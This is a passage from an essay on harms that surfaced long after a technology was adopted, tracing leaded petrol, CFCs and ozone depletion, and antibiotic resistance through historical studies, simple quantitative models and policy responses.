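Edsall gave almost no weight to reports that nobody had been sick because, he said, in any trade that used lead, a few workers developed the recognisable colic or paralysis, while many more had anaemia, stomach trouble or vague ill health that doctors put down to something else. Detroit's health commissioner, Henry Vaughan, then described a survey of this kind. His staff had interviewed 170 filling-station men with an average of 11 months' exposure. Nine had been ill at some point, and the one who had blamed the petrol withdrew the claim under further questioning. Vaughan called the results entirely negative, but added that he would have to rely on people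 who could foresee a cumulative poisoning.

### The committee of January 1926

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a publicly funded committee of seven experts to report by the new year, about seven months away. William Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins, chaired it, and Edsall was a member. Public Health Service doctors examined 252 men for the committee, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, where people had used the fuel longest.

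| Men examined | Number | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash in their stools |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | More than 80% |

The study was careful for its time. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and the other examiners did not know which group he belonged to. The study included factory workers to check that its methods could detect lead poisoning in men who had it, and the methods did detect it.

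None of the men who used or handled leaded petrol had clear symptoms. The drivers using it had no more lead in their stools than the other drivers. The garage workers did have more, and those with the greatest exposure had the most. They also had more red blood cells with the dark specks that lead produces. The committee took this as a sign that lead was beginning to build up in their bodies, at a level well below that of the factory workers.

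In its report to the U.S. Public Health Service (1926), the committee found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, as long as regulations governed its sale and use. The median exposure had been about two years, and the committee wrote that the negative result "holds good only for a period of this duration". It warned that conditions might be very different if leaded petrol came into wide use, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to recognisable poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The committee said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and that Congress should pay for it.

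The committee was right to be cautious, and its study had other weaknesses. All 252 subjects were grown men fit enough to work, so the study provided no evidence about children. The two groups of drivers also drove on the same streets in Dayton, so they breathed some of each other's exhaust. Comparing them could show how much extra lead a man took in by driving a car on leaded petrol, but not how much the whole town was taking in from the exhaust.

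The committee also had poor information about street air. Its pharmacologist, Reid Hunt, made what he called a very tentative estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. Kovarik traces this estimate to a test in which the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory concluded that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. Compared with the Philadelphia figures, Hunt's estimate was too low by about the same factor as Henderson's was too high.

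### Kehoe's rule and the missing follow-up

Congress did not fund the follow-up, and the Public Health Service never carried it out. Nriagu reports that the Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry most concerned should pay for any further studies, since there was no evidence of immediate danger. In *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use*, Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues (1928) presented their own work on the fuel as the further investigation the committee had recommended. A later report from the Kettering Laboratory, which Kehoe directed at the University of Cincinnati, compared the lead in the same subjects' excreta in 1927 and 1929, and acknowledged that the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation had paid for the work. Kehoe was also the corporation's medical director.

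At the 1925 conference, Kehoe had said that the companies would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show "an actual hazard". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a valuable material on the basis of opinions. Alan Loeb, a historian of the episode, calls this the Kehoe rule. It puts the burden of proof on those who fear harm and lets the product stay on sale while they look for proof.

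The rule has some merit. M. de M. Touart, who had treated the Bayway workers, proposed the reverse, that the companies should withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. No study could have shown that. J. F. Cole, defending leaded petrol in 1975, fairly argued that nobody is absolutely certain that any substance has no ill effects, and that a society which demanded such certainty would have to give up a great deal.

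But Kehoe's rule protects the public only if someone is looking for the harm and has a good chance of finding it. For about four decades, the main source of information was a laboratory funded by the seller. Kehoe himself described it as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public. The funding did not necessarily make its findings false, but the company's promise to stop depended on proof that the company had little incentive to seek and nobody else had the money to look for. Because lead accumulates, the rule also guaranteed a long delay even with honest and competent research, since millions of people would have had thirty years of exposure before anyone could prove the harm from it.

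The case for waiting also rested on a claim that lead had no substitute. In April 1925, Midgley told chemists that lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Yet Kovarik found company correspondence about blends with alcohol and benzene, including a 1922 memo in which Midgley called alcohol "the fuel of the future". Benzene turned out to cause cancer, so not every alternative would have been an improvement. Still, the companies compared leaded petrol with having no remedy for knock, when they should have compared it with the next best fuel.

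### Patterson's distinction between typical and natural

Kehoe eventually looked for an unexposed population in a farming village outside Mexico City, and found lead there too, in the food, the utensils and the villagers. He concluded that people had always absorbed lead and that the body could cope with it. In experiments on volunteers, some lasting years, he found that people came to excrete as much lead as they took in. He argued that lead did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children, and that the public was safely under these thresholds.

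The body-burden equation predicts the balance he observed, but it predicts a balance at every level of intake. Someone who absorbs ten times as much lead also ends up excreting as much as they take in, with ten times as much stored in the body. A balance between intake and output therefore shows only that the amount of lead stored has stopped rising, not that it is harmless.

The challenge came from a geochemist, Clair Patterson of the California Institute of Technology, who had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. To do so he had to keep modern lead out of his samples, and he found it in the air, the water and his own hair. In a 1965 paper he argued that Kehoe and others had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones. From the geochemistry of lead, he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount. Nriagu gives Patterson's figures for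 lead in air as 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre before industry and more than one in modern cities, about 2,000 times as much. Patterson's later work on layers of Greenland ice, which preserve a dated record of what fell from the air, supported his argument.

If Patterson was right, Kehoe's Mexican villagers and the men from Columbus had also been exposed to lead contamination, only less than garage workers had, and finding lead in everyone was evidence that everyone was contaminated. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could see its faults and demolish it.

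Patterson had stronger evidence about exposure than about illness. He said Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult", and told a Senate committee in 1966 that an organism responds to a poison along a continuum, with no abrupt point at which harm begins. That was a reasonable inference from toxicology, but he had not measured anybody's health. His evidence about exposure did remove the main reason for thinking ordinary lead levels were safe, which was the belief that people had always lived with them.

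### Milk teeth

A blood test is a poor guide to how much lead a child absorbed several years earlier. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, realised that milk teeth would be a better guide, because teeth store lead much as bone does and children shed them at about the age they start school. He and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared the lead content with the children's intelligence and behaviour. In results published in 1979, children with more lead in their teeth had IQs about five points lower and did worse at school. None of the children had been treated for lead poisoning.

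Poverty could explain some of the link between lead and lower scores, because poor children tend to absorb more lead and also tend to score lower for other reasons. Needleman adjusted for social and economic status, but such adjustments are never complete. Critics with ties to the lead industry also accused him of manipulating the data. Kovarik reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the accusation and that a later misconduct inquiry vindicated Needleman. Needleman's own account of the dispute is not neutral. The better reason to believe the result is that researchers in several countries found the same pattern in different children.

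In response, American health authorities lowered the blood lead level they considered a concern in children. In the 1960s they regarded 60 micrograms per decilitre as elevated, but since 2021 a level of 3.5 has prompted follow-up. A child with 20 micrograms would have been counted in 1965 among those leaded petrol had not harmed, and would now be treated or investigated.

### The phase-out

Leaded petrol began to disappear in the United States partly for a reason unrelated to health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and car makers planned to achieve them with catalytic converters. Lead would ruin the platinum in these, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. Separately, the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol to protect health. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld that order and ended Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, holding that the Act was precautionary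 and that the agency did not have to prove actual harm first.

The average gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and from January 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Kovarik reports that the average blood lead of children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Other sources of lead were declining too, but the timing suggests that petrol contributed, because between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the first sale. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

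### Estimates of the damage

The most quoted estimate of the harm comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They calculate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 points each on average.

Researchers began with blood tests from 11,616 children under five, which a national health survey collected between 1976 and 2016. No comparable tests exist for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead back to 1940 from petrol sales, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. This gave a distribution of childhood blood lead for each birth year. They then multiplied the number of people at each level by the IQ loss that an international pooled study had associated with it, and added up the results.

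The losses were very uneven. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points, while those born since 2001 lost far less. Among children aged three to five in the late 1970s, average blood lead was 20.8 micrograms for Black children and 14.9 for white children.

McFarland and colleagues acknowledge that the early part of the series is a prediction. This matters a good deal because people born between 1961 and 1975 account for about two-fifths of the total, and the model estimates their exposure from petrol sales rather than blood tests. It assumes that a ton of lead burned in 1965 raised children's blood lead as much as a ton burned in 1980. That may not be true, since by 1980 city soils held decades of old lead that children were still swallowing. In defence of the assumption, they point out that in other countries blood lead rose with petrol lead by about as much as it later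 fell.

The figure covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, so it overstates the loss from petrol alone, even if petrol was the largest source for most of the period. Any error in the pooled study's estimate of IQ loss, which comes from observing children rather than from experiments, also carries over to the figure. McFarland and colleagues give the total as 824,097,690 points, with margins of error for the number of people exposed but none for the IQ loss itself. The true loss could be larger, because blood tests miss part of a child's cumulative exposure. The method supports little more precision than "several hundred million points".

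The same three researchers extended the method to mental health in December 2024. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* reports that lead reduced the well-being of 151 million Americans, with the greatest losses among those born between 1965 and 1980. The figure in the journal article is 151 million additional mental disorders, and one person can have several. Aaron Reuben compared the effect on most people to a low-grade fever, which makes life a little harder but doesn't send anyone to a doctor.

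This newer estimate is less secure than the one for IQ. Both use the same reconstruction of childhood blood lead, so the newer one isn't an independent check on the first. It also depends on the assumption that lead caused the depression, anxiety and personality changes that other studies have linked to it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that lead lowers IQ, and mental illness has many other causes that also vary between generations.

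## Harm that appears far away and past a threshold: CFCs

CFCs do no harm at the concentrations people meet at home. A doctor in the 1950s could have found lead in children's blood, but would have found nothing wrong with a family whose refrigerator contained CFCs. The gases do their damage years after they escape, in the stratosphere, which begins about 15 kilometres up, and the people harmed may never have owned a refrigerator.

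### A safer refrigerant

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or dimethyl ether. If the pipes corroded or broke, the gas could burn, explode or poison the household. As Schummer (2020) recounts in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a General Motors team under Midgley solved the problem in the 1930s with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which the Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had begun making in 1891. A CFC is a simple hydrocarbon, such as methane, with chlorine and fluorine in place of all its hydrogen. Swarts had seen no commercial use for these compounds because they reacted with almost nothing, but this made them well suited to refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam, solvents and fire extinguishers.

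The early record was good evidence about fire and poisoning. A dangerous leak does visible harm within hours, so after a few years of wide sales, q, the chance that a real hazard would already have shown up, was close to 1. On both counts, CFCs were much safer than the gases they replaced, and later research has not changed that.

The same stability caused the trouble. Ammonia that leaks from a refrigerator dissolves in rain within days. CFCs don't dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere can't break them up, so they stay in the air for decades. Schummer thinks chemists were slow to worry about this because they believed they could learn all they needed to know about a compound from its structure. CFC molecules are very simple, which gave chemists an "illusion of perfect knowledge and safety". No chemist then thought of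 damage to ozone as a property a compound could have.

### From the spray can to the ozone layer

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA. Other reactions keep turning ozone back into ordinary oxygen, so the amount settles at the level where it forms as fast as it breaks down. Anything that speeds up only the breakdown makes it settle at a lower level.

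Spray cans release CFCs during use, and refrigerators release them when they leak or are scrapped. The molecules are about four times as heavy as air, but winds mix them through the lower atmosphere. They enter the stratosphere slowly. Temperature there rises with height, so warm air from below stops rising at the boundary, and only a little crosses each year.

High in the stratosphere the gas meets ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 220 nanometres, which never gets down to the lower atmosphere. This light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule:

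*CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl*

The free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The two steps turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat the steps many thousands of times. This is why a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can affect the ozone layer.

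At any given time, much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, two compounds that don't destroy ozone. Early modellers treated these as fairly safe stores of chlorine, which they are in most of the stratosphere.

Over Antarctica they are not. In the winter darkness a ring of strong wind, the polar vortex, cuts the air off from warmer latitudes, and the air inside becomes cold enough for thin clouds of ice and nitric acid to form. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two storage compounds turn into forms of chlorine that ordinary visible light can split. When the sun comes back in spring, it frees a great deal of chlorine at once, and a different cycle begins:

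*2 ClO → ClOOCl → 2 Cl + O₂*

This cycle needs no loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that time of year. The sun is so low that its light crosses a great thickness of air, which lets visible light through but blocks almost all the ultraviolet needed to make new ozone. For several weeks chlorine destroys ozone quickly while hardly any new ozone forms, and up to half of the ozone disappears.

The polar cycle also explains why the harm came on so suddenly. The cycle starts when two ClO molecules meet, so its speed depends on the square of their concentration. With a tenth as much ClO, it runs a hundred times more slowly. It also needs the clouds, which form only below a certain temperature. Measurements over Antarctica when chlorine was low would therefore have shown almost nothing. They would have been a poor guide to the effects of three or four times as much chlorine, because years with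 little chlorine and years with a lot are not exchangeable in the sense used earlier.

### Why decades of use were weak evidence

By 1974 people had been using CFCs for about forty years without any sign of harm to the atmosphere. That sounds like a long test, but most of the gas was recent. If emissions have long been growing by a fraction g each year, then

*share of all past emissions from the last n years = 1 − 1/(1 + g)ⁿ*

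If emissions grow by 10 per cent a year, 49 per cent of everything ever emitted dates from the last seven years and 85 per cent from the last twenty. Thirty years of such growth produce only about as much as ten years of emissions at the final rate. CFC production grew faster. Schummer puts production of the two main types at about 20,000 tons in 1945 and more than 800,000 in 1974, an average increase of 13.6 per cent a year. At that rate, half of the total comes from the last five and a half years.

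Most of this gas had also not yet done anything. The earlier equation for lead in the body works for CFCs in the atmosphere too, with emissions E in place of intake and a stock B that breaks down after τ years on average. While both grow at the rate g, the yearly growth of the stock, gB, equals what goes in minus what breaks down, E − B/τ. The stock is therefore E/(g + 1/τ). Everything emitted so far adds up to E/g, and dividing the stock by that total gives

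*share of past emissions still intact = gτ/(1 + gτ)*

If CFC emissions grew by 10 per cent a year and the molecules had a lifetime of 100 years, about nine-tenths (10/11) of all the CFCs ever released would still be in the atmosphere with their chlorine attached.

By the same arithmetic, waiting for damage and then holding emissions steady would have helped little. If manufacturers had frozen emissions at the 1974 level, the stock would have kept rising until breakdown matched emissions, at Eτ, which is eleven times the 1974 stock. If they had stopped completely, 61 per cent of the gas would still have been in the air fifty years later. Molina and Rowland, the chemists who first gave the warning, put the lifetimes at 40 to 150 years, which would have left 29 to 72 per cent after fifty years.

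The damage done by 1974 was too small to notice. Later analysis found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes fell by about 2 per cent a decade between 1970 and 1991. At that rate, the loss from 1970 to 1974 would have been less than 1 per cent, and weather changes ozone levels by more than that from one week to the next. The chance of detecting the loss was close to zero, so the lack of observed damage was almost no evidence against ozone loss.

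### A warning from published data

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, was the first person to find out where CFCs went, though he was not looking for a hazard. He wanted to use them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres, since industry in the north made nearly all of them, and he had invented a detector that could detect one part of a gas in a trillion parts of air. A funding panel turned him down because it thought such a measurement impossible. He sailed towards Antarctica in 1971 anyway, found CFCs along the whole route, and concluded that nothing was removing them.

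In their 1973 paper on the voyage, Lovelock and his colleagues wrote that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard". They were right about the danger of breathing them, since the concentrations were far too small to poison anyone. But the paper also reported that CFCs were accumulating and that no known process removed them, which should have worried people.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, read Lovelock's results and wondered what became of the gas. He gave the question to Mario Molina, who joined his group in the autumn of 1973. By then, other scientists had shown that traces of some substances could destroy ozone catalytically. In 1970, Paul Crutzen had described how nitrogen oxides do this, and people were worrying about exhaust from supersonic aircraft and the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland took about four months and did no new experiments, because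 other chemists had already published every reaction rate they needed. They submitted their paper to *Nature* in January 1974, arguing that CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere, break up only in the stratosphere, and release chlorine that destroys ozone repeatedly. They also warned that the loss would continue for a long time even if production stopped at once.

They expected ozone to fall faster and for longer than it did, because they had left out a reaction that takes chlorine out of circulation and had relied on some inaccurate published rates. They also knowingly left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which nobody understood well enough to include.

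The industry denied most of the argument and pointed to volcanoes as a natural source of chlorine. DuPont, the largest American producer, said it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925. This time, scientists whom the industry didn't pay were already measuring the gases, and they soon confirmed that both CFCs and ClO were in the stratosphere. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that used CFCs. Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway soon followed the American ban of 1978.

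### Falling estimates

The US National Academy of Sciences estimated several times how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept using CFCs and similar gases. Its 1976 estimate was 7.5 per cent. In 1979 a panel led by Harold Schiff raised this to 16.5 per cent, with half the loss expected within thirty years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, compared this estimate with a British government report that said scientists understood too little for such figures to mean much.

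The British doubts looked reasonable two years later, when *Ozone Depletion* (Science News, 1982) reported that the estimates had halved, which would put the loss at about 8 per cent. The Academy gave a still lower estimate in 1984. *Atmospheric chemistry* (Schiff, 1984) cited four Academy reports from eight years, none of which had forecast a hole over Antarctica.

The revisions came largely from better measurements of how fast the reactions run, so each estimate improved on the one before. But all four panels relied on models that left out the polar clouds, and better rates for the reactions in the models could not reveal the effect of the missing reactions. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere kept rising, though a policymaker in 1984 could easily have taken the decline in the estimates since 1979 as a sign that there was less cause for alarm.

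### The loss over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s by recording how much ultraviolet light got through. The full records took more than a year to reach Cambridge by ship. In the 1980s Jonathan Shanklin, a young scientist at the Survey, plotted the springtime ozone minimum for every year. His graph showed a long decline, which persuaded his senior colleague Joseph Farman that the change was real.

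Scientists measure ozone overhead in Dobson units, and a hundred units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure and temperature. The October value at Halley had once been around 300 units, but in 1983 it fell below 200 for the first time. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the result in *Nature* in May 1985 and suggested that chlorine from CFCs had caused the decline.

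There were still two serious alternatives to their explanation. Some scientists thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others blamed the solar cycle. Shanklin has pointed out that the Halley measurements covered more than one solar cycle, which should have ruled out the solar explanation at once. Farman also argued that winds and temperatures over the station had not changed. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chemical reactions on cloud particles led to the ozone loss, and in 1987 NASA flew aircraft into the region and found strong evidence for this.

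### How the satellites missed it

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but the agency didn't report the hole first. A popular explanation, only partly true, is that a computer program threw away the low readings as errors, and nobody at NASA knew until they went back to the data after Farman's paper. Schummer repeats a milder form of this story.

RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, reviewed what the NASA team had said and written. The program did flag any value below 180 units, because nobody had seen one below 200 and the instrument's calibration didn't extend that far, but it kept the readings. When the team processed the data for October 1983 in August 1984, they noticed a large increase in flagged values and investigated. They needed to compare the values with readings from a ground instrument, and the only Antarctic ones they could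 readily get came from the South Pole, which showed a healthy 300 units. Those readings were wrong because the operators had been reading the wrong channels on the instrument, as the South Pole group reported in 1986.

By December 1984 the NASA team trusted the satellite enough to submit an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference. The abstract supports the NASA team's claim that they had found the low values themselves before the paper appeared. In a later interview, Farman complained that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of one October's data without telling anybody to look at it.

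A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also found very low ozone at Syowa station in 1982, but few people noticed when he published the finding in 1984. Shanklin had written to NASA to ask whether the satellite confirmed the low values at Halley. He got no reply, which he later called fortunate in a comment on RealClimate's account.

The satellite had measured the loss correctly. Detection was delayed because the instrument at the only site where the satellite team could check its readings was faulty, and because the groups with good data had little contact with one another. According to RealClimate, another group would soon have published if Farman's team had not. Even so, a hole covering most of a continent went unreported for a year and a half after October 1983, while several countries were measuring ozone there.

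### Right about the cause, wrong about the rest

Molina and Rowland correctly identified which gases would damage the ozone layer and how, but the forecasts built on their work were wrong about the size, place and date of the damage. Forecasters expected the layer to thin gradually around the world, by perhaps a tenth over many decades. The thinning did occur, but the first loss detected was far larger and came only eleven years after the warning, over Antarctica, where almost no one lives.

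The case for cutting emissions depended on chlorine destroying ozone and CFCs lasting for decades, not on the disputed numbers, so these errors mattered less than they might have. Neither claim weakened between 1974 and 1985. Governments that had waited for the estimates to settle would have learned how much was still in dispute, but nothing about the ozone loss over Antarctica. The missing reactions made the harm worse, but they could have made it milder, as the reaction that Molina and Rowland had overlooked did.

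One success doesn't show that arguments of this kind are usually right. A few years before the CFC warning, scientists had feared that water vapour from supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer through a similar catalytic cycle. The chemistry was real, but the effect turned out to be very small compared with that of natural sources. Weighing the two warnings in 1974 required comparing amounts as well as mechanisms, and CFCs stood out because they were accumulating fast and nothing else removed them before they reached the stratosphere.

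### The Montreal Protocol and the slow recovery

Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper appeared, but it set no limits on CFC production. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required cuts, and later amendments turned them into a ban. Scientists had not yet settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss when the negotiators met, and they confirmed a worldwide decline only in 1988. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the Protocol. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers it, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

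The atmosphere has responded much more slowly, as the long lifetimes of these gases imply. WMO reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. Axios, in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), notes that old insulation and landfills still hold banned chemicals, which gradually leak into the air. Ozone fell from the 1970s to the mid-1990s and has been recovering slowly since about 2000, according to Steinbrecht (2026).

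The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic, and about two decades later over the Antarctic. The full report of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

Those dates assume that countries keep emissions down, and two recent findings show how they might fail to. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that new emissions of one of the main CFCs had begun around 2012, and traced them to eastern Asia. The Protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected this use to shrink and only about 0.5 per cent to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found that the use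 grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. As Down To Earth reports in *Repair delayed* (2026), they calculate that this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. That implies recovery in 2066 without the delay, so they must be measuring recovery differently from the assessment, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

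The ozone hole also varies from year to year. In 2025 it was among the smallest of recent decades. In 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency. The hole was larger because of atmospheric conditions, not a rise in ozone-depleting chemicals. Large-scale atmospheric waves, which usually disturb the polar vortex, were unusually weak in August and September, so the vortex stayed large and more of the air was cold enough for clouds to form.

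Someone who looked only at the 2025 ozone hole would have thought the problem was nearly over, while someone who looked only at the 2026 hole would have thought the Protocol was failing. Chlorine concentration is a better guide than the hole's area because it changes little with the weather. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The 2026 hole was also shallower than the worst holes. *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (CIRES, 2026) gives its lowest reading over the South Pole as 105 Dobson units, compared with the record low of 92 in 2006.

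## Harm caused by adaptation to the technology: antibiotics

Penicillin fails more often now than when doctors began using it in the 1940s because its use has selected for resistant bacteria. The drug is no more poisonous than it was. Unlike lead and CFCs, which did harm by accumulating, an antibiotic gradually loses its benefit.

The early evidence correctly indicated that penicillin was not poisonous. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it in 1928, found it was the first substance he had tested that harmed bacteria more than it harmed white blood cells. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), he called it "to all intents and purposes non-poisonous". Some patients turned out to be allergic, but millions of others took it safely. Their recovery was good evidence that penicillin worked against the bacteria of the 1940s, but poor evidence that it would still work decades later.

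### How use favours resistance

Bacteria copy their DNA each time they divide, and the copies contain occasional errors, called mutations. A few mutations protect the cell from a drug, for instance by altering the part of the cell that the drug attacks. Resistant variants can therefore exist before anyone takes the drug. If one cell in 100 million is resistant, an infection of a billion bacteria contains about ten resistant cells. The drug kills most of the others, and the survivors multiply with less competition for food and space, a process biologists call selection.

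Fleming had seen something similar between species. His first practical use for penicillin was to add it to culture dishes, where it stopped sensitive bacteria from growing and let him isolate insensitive ones such as the whooping-cough bacillus. He also mixed staphylococci with a violet species that penicillin doesn't affect and grew the mixture beside the mould. The violet bacteria flourished near the mould, where penicillin held the staphylococci back, but farther away the staphylococci completely suppressed them.

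Bacteria can also take up resistance genes from one another, even across species, on mobile pieces of DNA. Biologists showed this in the 1960s, as the European Environment Agency recounts, having first known of resistance as something a mutant passed to its descendants. A harmless gut bacterium can pass resistance to one that causes disease, so a drug given to pigs can affect the treatment of people. One piece of DNA may carry genes against several drugs, so using any one of those drugs can favour resistance to all of them.

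Correct use of antibiotics also selects for resistance, because the drugs reach harmless bacteria in the patient's gut and on the skin as well as the bacteria causing the illness.

### Why the early record looks clean

Suppose that one bacterium in 100 million of some species is resistant. In each cycle of treatment across a town, the drug kills half the sensitive bacteria and none of the resistant ones, so the odds that a bacterium is resistant double:

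*odds of resistance after n cycles = 2ⁿ ÷ 100,000,000*

The table gives the share of the town's strains that are resistant. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of a doctor's 50 patients has a resistant infection, if each patient is infected with a random one of these strains.

| Treatment cycles | Share resistant | Chance of at least one resistant case in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
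| 15 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 23 | 7.7% | 98% |
| 27 | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 91% | Almost 100% |

After 20 cycles, the drug still works on 99 per cent of infections, and the doctor has probably not seen it fail through resistance. Seven cycles later it fails on more than half. Someone who drew a straight line through the first 20 cycles would expect resistance to reach about 2 per cent by the fortieth.

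The doctor's record is clean after 15 cycles, but the chance q that the problem would already have shown is only 0.016. Pooling the records of 5,000 patients raises the chance of at least one resistant case to 81 per cent. A laboratory could do better still by spreading a few hundred million bacteria on dishes containing the drug and counting the colonies that grew. If it repeated the test every few cycles, it would find the doubling long before any doctor noticed.

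Patients are not exchangeable in this example, because treating the early ones changes the bacteria that later ones catch.

The model leaves out the fact that a mutation that protects a bacterium from a drug often slows its growth when the drug is absent. Suppose this slower growth reduces the odds of resistance by 10 per cent in every cycle without the drug. If the town uses the drug in one cycle out of four, resistance still rises, since 2 × 0.9³ is about 1.46. If it uses the drug in one cycle out of eight, resistance slowly falls, since 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96. On these figures, a town that used the drug sparingly enough could keep it working indefinitely.

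Recovery would be much slower than the original loss. At a doubling per cycle, resistance takes about 7 cycles to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If the town then stopped using the drug altogether, resistance would take about 44 cycles to fall back to 1 per cent. It might take longer, because further mutations can reduce the disadvantage that resistant bacteria have when the drug is absent.

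The model also leaves out chance, hygiene and travel. A few resistant cells may die out by chance, and a hospital that keeps infections from spreading slows resistance without changing its prescriptions. A traveller may bring in a resistant strain that is already common elsewhere, in which case the town starts near the middle of the table. The example explains why resistance can seem to appear suddenly, but it can't be used to determine when any real drug will fail.

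### The warnings, 1940 to 1969

The first evidence that bacteria could destroy penicillin came before doctors had published any results from treating patients with it. In December 1940, Abraham and Chain's *An Enzyme from Bacteria able to Destroy Penicillin* described a substance that some bacteria make and that breaks the drug down. They had found it in *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that penicillin hardly affected anyway. The paper proved that some bacteria already had a defence against penicillin, but it did not show that this defence would become common among the species whose infections penicillin cured, and it did not warn about future patients.

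Fleming warned about resistance near the end of his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He said it was easy to make bacteria resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little penicillin to kill them, and that this had occasionally happened in the body too. He feared a time when anyone could buy the drug in a shop. In his example, a Mr X with a sore throat takes too little penicillin and is left with resistant streptococci. He infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. The moral Fleming drew was "If you use penicillin, use enough."

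Fleming was right that resistance could spread and that one person's use could lead to another person's death. But he spoke of the drug "educating" microbes, as though each learned to resist, and he blamed underdosing. His advice would have discouraged Mr X from taking half a dose, but it would not have discouraged a doctor from prescribing a full dose to every patient with a cold, which penicillin cannot cure because viruses cause colds.

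At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber tested patients' staphylococci, bacteria that commonly infect wounds. About one in seven strains resisted penicillin in 1946, and well over half did by 1948. The resistant strains made an enzyme that destroyed penicillin. They had mostly spread from patient to patient, and few had become resistant during a patient's treatment. This fits selection better than education, and the rapid rise resembles the steep part of the model's curve.

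By the 1960s the concern had extended to farmers' practice of adding small doses of antibiotics to feed to make healthy animals gain weight faster. In 1968, after outbreaks of food poisoning from salmonella that resisted several drugs, the British government appointed a committee under Michael Swann. Its 1969 report recommended requiring a prescription for any feed antibiotic that doctors or vets relied on, or whose use would make another treatment less effective. The committee admitted that the evidence was incomplete but judged it sound enough to act on.

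### How new drugs hid the problem

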